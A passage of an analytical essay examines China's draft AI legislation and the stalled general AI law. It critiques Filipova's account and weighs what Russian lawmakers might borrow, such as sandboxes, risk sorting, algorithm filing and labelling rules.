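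Providers, the companies that put AI products and services on the market, would bear most of the responsibility. Developers would have to help them, for instance by explaining an algorithm or assessing a model's risks. If a bank's customer service ran on another company's model, the developer could not cite a contract clause or a trade secret to avoid explaining it. In the DigiChina forum, Qiheng Chen called this division of responsibility clearer than the generative AI measures, which treat both kinds of company as service providers. Filipova's account follows his closely, including his complaint that the draft makes no special provision for open-source models.

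The draft's main instrument is a "negative list" of activities for which companies would need a permit. They would only have to register for everything else. But the drafters did not write the list or say how officials should compile it. Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology, so the draft alone cannot show how strict the law would be.

Article 43 provides for stricter oversight of foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can serve many purposes. An independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, would report on each model every year. Filipova sees this as a sign that China was learning risk-based regulation from Europe. The negative list would have been a better example, because by her own account the EU judges risk by the area and nature of a use, whereas Article 43 covers a type of model regardless of its use.

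Filipova leaves out the drafters' proposal for a National AI Office to coordinate the competing agencies, which is the proposal most relevant to the drawbacks she lists. Shi thought the office would succeed only if it had real powers of its own and the powers of existing regulators were limited.

Filipova also overstates the draft's political support. She infers from the lead drafter's position that "influential Chinese politicians" backed it. In his introduction to the forum, Graham Webster refers only to "influential policy thinkers", and she omits his warning about an earlier draft. Scholars from the same academy drafted a personal information law in 2005, but the project then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that the legislature passed in 2021.

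### The general AI law that has not come

Filipova saw the Model Law as grounds for "cautiously predicting" a shift from separate rules to comprehensive regulation. At first, events seemed to support her forecast. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the State Council planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature in 2024. That April, several universities and legal institutes published a second version of the Model Law, which kept the negative list. Another group of scholars wrote a rival draft, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The rival draft's first stated purpose is to promote technological innovation.

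Work on the AI law then slowed. In March 2025 the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on AI and other emerging fields. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) linked this caution to industry's calls for growth and to rivalry with the United States. The State Council's yearly agenda, published two months later, moved the AI law no higher, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025).

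Lawmakers meanwhile added AI to an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law. The Standing Committee gave a draft amendment its second reading in October 2025. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports that the draft supported basic AI research and infrastructure and called for better ethical standards and closer monitoring of risks. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* lists the law as amended that year. This was a small step in the direction Filipova expected, because it put general provisions on AI into a law, which ranks above bylaws, but it did not replace the sectoral rules.

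China's legislative plans for 2026 are mixed on AI. The Standing Committee's plan, the *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan*, schedules 34 bills for review but lists the "healthy development" of AI only among preparatory projects, which lawmakers will take up if circumstances allow. The State Council promised in the preface to its plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. However, the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 42 draft laws, 14 for submission and 28 in preparation, and none is an AI law.

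Officials have since repeated the promise. On 31 July, the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would speed up work on the AI law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November, one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with separate laws or rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Wang gave no date for one in his reported remarks.

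Filipova set no deadline for a general AI law, so the delay in passing one does not refute her. But it counts against her reason for expecting the change, since three years of scholars' drafts have not produced an official bill for the legislature to review. She may also have been wrong to see a general law as a departure from regulating sector by sector. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin describe sectoral rules as the way to gain experience for a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place". They recommend clearer rules on data and liability for the next three to five years, and would give the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment a higher legal rank when appropriate. On that view, China could keep its separate rules for years and still be moving toward a general law.

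## What could Russia take from the Chinese model?

Filipova gives Russia no advice in her 2024 article. She doesn't compare Chinese law with Russian law or address Russian lawmakers. She offers China's experience to "the rest of the world" as evidence of which options work, and the "prospects of national regulation" she aims to outline are China's.

In *Правовые подходы к регулированию искусственного интеллекта* (2025), another legal scholar, Yulia Kharitonova, makes the clearest Russian case for learning from China. She recommends narrow rules for particular kinds of AI, a Chinese way of sorting risks, and attention to traditional values. Russia has relied mostly on legal experiments and voluntary codes. Its binding rule on recommendation algorithms partly resembles China's, but Filipova says it grew out of a Russian ethics code.

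### Where Filipova places Russia

Filipova discusses Russian law in her textbook for master's students, *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, whose third edition UNN published in 2025. She sorts national approaches into three models. In the soft model, which she illustrates with the United States, governments publish strategies and companies largely regulate themselves. The EU's hard model relies mainly on binding law. China's hybrid model combines voluntary norms with binding rules for particular sectors.

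She concludes that Russia is closer to the United States than to the EU or China. The features she lists for each are these:

| | EU | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One comprehensive law | Separate rules by sector | Scattered rules with many gaps | Separate rules by sector |
| Strictness | Hard | Flexible | Soft | Soft |
| Starting point | Control harmful effects | Realise AI's potential | Keep global leadership | Help AI develop and remove barriers |
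| Duties based on risk | Yes | Beginnings, in the draft AI law | Yes | Yes |
| Wide self-regulation | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

Russia and China have the same entry for scope, so they differ in how strict their rules are and how much the state leaves to companies. Russia could even count as hybrid by Filipova's definition, because it has both voluntary codes and binding rules for particular sectors. Her classification makes more sense if it is based on how many binding rules a country has. Russia had few on AI at the start of 2025, where her account ends, and most of them were meant to make the technology easier to test and use.

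Filipova criticises Russia's soft approach to regulating AI. Russian lawmakers move slowly, she writes, so as not to hold up the technology, and they leave what they can to codes of ethics. The main Russian code dates from 2021. An industry alliance whose members include Sber, Yandex and VK prepared it with the economy ministry and a government research centre. Companies that break such a code face no legal liability. In her textbook, Filipova writes that such codes reflect large developers' wish to delay laws that would restrict them. She expects that growing awareness of the risks, including risks to humanity's survival, may move Russia towards binding law, but she saw no sign of this in the government's plans.

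Filipova does not recommend that Russia copy any Chinese rule, and she draws no lesson from China for Russia in her chapters on regulatory models and on national law. She does accept that Chinese rules can encourage legislation elsewhere, as in the United States.

Her reluctance fits her view that no model is best everywhere. She quotes the legal scholar Yuri Arzamasov, who wrote that a model can work well in one legal system and fail badly in another. She also cites Andrei Neznamov, a lawyer at Sberbank, when she explains that each state can combine several approaches into its own model. This is a reasonable caution against copying, but a Russian lawmaker couldn't use it to decide which Chinese rules would work in Russia.

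Filipova's textbook chapter on China repeats several mistakes from her 2024 article, including the supposed ban on discriminatory user tags and the supposed appeal to the courts. Readers using it to decide what Russia could take from the Chinese model would need to check it against the Chinese texts. In 2024 she saw China and the EU as rivals for the lead in regulation, but in the textbook she puts the EU first and China second.

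Begishev and Tomashevski praised the book but found Filipova's position unclear on which basic principles should balance innovation against citizens' rights, who should answer for harm done by "smart" robots, and whether rules on AI belong to one branch of law or to many.

The criticism about principles is fair, though the book does list four: priority for human rights and for the safety of society and the state, transparency, equal access to AI, and the right to refuse to deal with it. Filipova presents them as the view of legal scholars, citing a 2020 collective monograph, and adds that respect for human dignity stands above them all. But she doesn't explain what should happen when these principles conflict with the development of the technology, which is the balance the reviewers asked about. Without an answer, it is hard to tell from her work how much of China's flexibility Russia should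 want.

### Russian law on AI

Russia, like China, began with a plan, a national AI strategy that President Putin approved in October 2019 and amended in February 2024. The strategy called for the necessary legal conditions by 2024 and a flexible system of regulation by 2030. The 2024 amendments added the principle of technological sovereignty, which means relying mainly on Russian technology. In a policy paper of August 2020, the government based regulation on encouragement and accepted restrictions only where a use of AI carries an objectively high risk of harm.

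Parliament passed two laws in 2020 to allow experiments with new technologies. The first, in April, set up a five-year trial in Moscow under special rules meant to help companies develop and introduce AI. The second, in July, allows "experimental legal regimes", also called regulatory sandboxes, elsewhere in the country. In a sandbox, companies can test a technology that existing law does not adequately cover, under rules written for the test. The economy ministry keeps the register of most of these regimes. Lawmakers last amended the sandbox law in July 2025, according to the list of Russian acts in *Международные и национальные особенности правового регулирования искусственного интеллекта*, by Elena Alferova and Elena Skurko (2026).

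Two more laws followed in July 2023. One provides a legal basis for crewless ships, and the other regulates recommendation algorithms on websites and apps.

Attempts at broader regulation have made less progress. In 2023 the digital ministry drafted a Digital Code to bring together scattered and contradictory rules on digital technology, including AI. The presidential council on civil legislation did not support it, and the ministry took it back to revise it. According to Filipova's textbook, which cites a December 2024 report in the official newspaper *Парламентская газета*, the drafters of the government's next policy paper on AI did not plan an AI law and preferred to regulate by sector.

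In an article accepted by the *RUDN Journal of Law* in April 2026, Alferova and Skurko wrote that no comprehensive federal law yet supported the national strategy. If Russian lawmakers want a general law, they have a template closer to home than China's. In April 2025 the Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics that Russia helped to found, adopted a template law on AI for its members. Filipova expected it to become the basis for harmonizing their national laws. During the drafting, the drafters put more weight on assessing risk and allowed states to restrict high-risk uses.

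### What Kharitonova would borrow

Kharitonova heads a research centre on AI law at Moscow State University and was one of the two official reviewers of Filipova's textbook before publication. She thinks Russian scholars have paid close attention to EU law and too little to China's. She also sees a weakness in Russia's strategy, because its principles remain largely recommendations and neither courts nor officials have interpreted them in any depth.

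Kharitonova's main practical suggestion is to keep rules narrow. China regulates one kind of AI at a time, and Russia already has a law for experiments. Kharitonova argues that lawmakers who combine the two can proceed very carefully by testing a technology in a sandbox and writing rules only for that type of system. This would fit existing Russian law better than her other proposals because it needs no new institution. It would also fit the government's stated preference for regulation by sector. But it brings the repetitive rules and competing agencies that Filipova found in China, and Kharitonova does not say how Russia would avoid them.

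She also prefers the Chinese treatment of risk. As she describes it, EU lawmakers sort AI products into classes, while the Chinese sort the different risks that a single product can create. Under the Chinese approach, for example, a chatbot's provider would have strict duties to prevent output that threatens national security and lighter duties for output that harms only private interests. Kharitonova thinks this suits generative AI better, since one model can write a recipe, a forged document or a political slogan. She also reports some scholars' concern that EU limits on high-risk systems could hold back generative AI and work with biometric data.

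The contrast is weaker than Kharitonova makes it. Chinese regulators also classify whole services. By her own account, the recommendation provisions sort providers by their influence on public opinion, number of users, type of content and importance of data. EU lawmakers do not treat generative AI only as a set of products, since they wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, including those that pose systemic risks. The only work she cites for the contrast in her conclusion is a 2020 survey of research on explainable AI, published before any of the three Chinese bylaws existed.

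The scheme also reflects a political choice to rank threats to the state as high risk and violations of purely private rights as low risk. If Russia adopted it unchanged, a person harmed by a false image would have weaker protection than the state. Lawmakers could sort a single product's risks without ranking them in this order, but Kharitonova does not discuss that possibility.

Her remaining argument concerns the requirement that Chinese providers uphold socialist morality, which she considers stricter than anything in the EU. She thinks it matches a trend in Russian law towards protecting "traditional spiritual and moral values", culture and historical memory. The stated aims are similar, but this requirement is the strict part of China's system. Kharitonova doesn't explain who would decide whether a model's output respected traditional values or what compliance would cost Russian developers.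 Such a duty could undo much of the flexibility she hopes to gain from narrow rules and sandboxes.

None of these proposals is Filipova's. She describes China's ideological control but doesn't recommend it to Russia.

### Alferova and Skurko on a comprehensive law

Alferova and Skurko, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' social science information institute, compare Russia with China and India. They want a federal AI law with a clear scope, well-founded definitions, a system of principles, rules on where it applies and provisions on ethics. The proposal comes from the Russian scholars Polyakova and Troyan, not from Chinese practice. Like Russia, China has no general AI law, so it could hardly have served as the model.

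Their account of China is mostly favourable. They cite Filipova's 2024 article for the view that China's flexible approach lowers barriers for developers, and they stress the many specific rules that protect digital sovereignty and data. But they also cite specialists who say that relatively weak protection of personal information, together with a strong central regulator, helped China to its leading position. Weak data protection would be a poor thing for Russia to copy, since its strategy promises to protect citizens' rights.

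Alferova and Skurko describe China's national database of faces mainly as an efficient tool that lets agencies identify people within seconds. Russia already has similar technology. They cite the Korean law professor Jaemin Lee, who wrote that most cameras in Moscow's surveillance project can recognise faces. Russia may learn more from China's 2025 measures on facial recognition, which preserve people's choice of how to verify their identity. Kharitonova does not mention these measures, which came out after she had submitted her article.

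### Filing, labels and a lead regulator

Russia has adopted some of China's requirements for recommendation algorithms, but Filipova's description of the 2023 Russian law mentions no duty to file information about them with the state. A Russian site that uses such algorithms must tell its users, publish the rules by which they work, disclose what data the system uses and where the data come from, and give an address for legal notices. If it doesn't, Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, can block the site until the owner corrects the violation. The Russian law informs the public, while Chinese filing also gives officials information they can compare across companies.

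The similarity does not prove that Russia copied China. In Filipova's account, the law followed a proposal in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, to write parts of the Russian ethics code into legislation. Senators made the proposal in December 2021, days before the CAC issued its final provisions on recommendation algorithms, though a Chinese draft was already public. Kharitonova describes filing in some detail and reports that Chinese regulators expect it to make AI more transparent, but she does not list it among her lessons for Russia. Some Russian scholars want stricter control than filing. I. A. Zyryanov of the Saratov State Law Academy has proposed a federal constitutional law requiring state licensing of AI. Gadis Gadzhiev, a retired judge of the Constitutional Court, thinks changes to ordinary laws, such as the civil code, are enough.

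Labelling AI-generated content was voluntary in Russia in early 2025. In March 2024 Sber, Yandex, MTS AI and several universities, including Filipova's own, signed a declaration on generative AI. They agreed that it is ethical to tell users that a service uses generative AI when this is not obvious. The declaration is a promise made only by its signatories, whereas China's deep synthesis provisions make some labels a legal requirement. Alferova and Skurko nonetheless list the two together as if both were legal acts that require labels.

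The Russian system Filipova describes has no counterpart to the CAC. Roskomnadzor can block sites, the economy ministry oversees experiments, the digital ministry drafts legislation and Rosstandart approves technical standards. Kharitonova notes that supervisory bodies in different countries work on different principles, but she doesn't propose a single Russian regulator. China's experience would be a weak argument for one, because the CAC shares control of AI with several other agencies.
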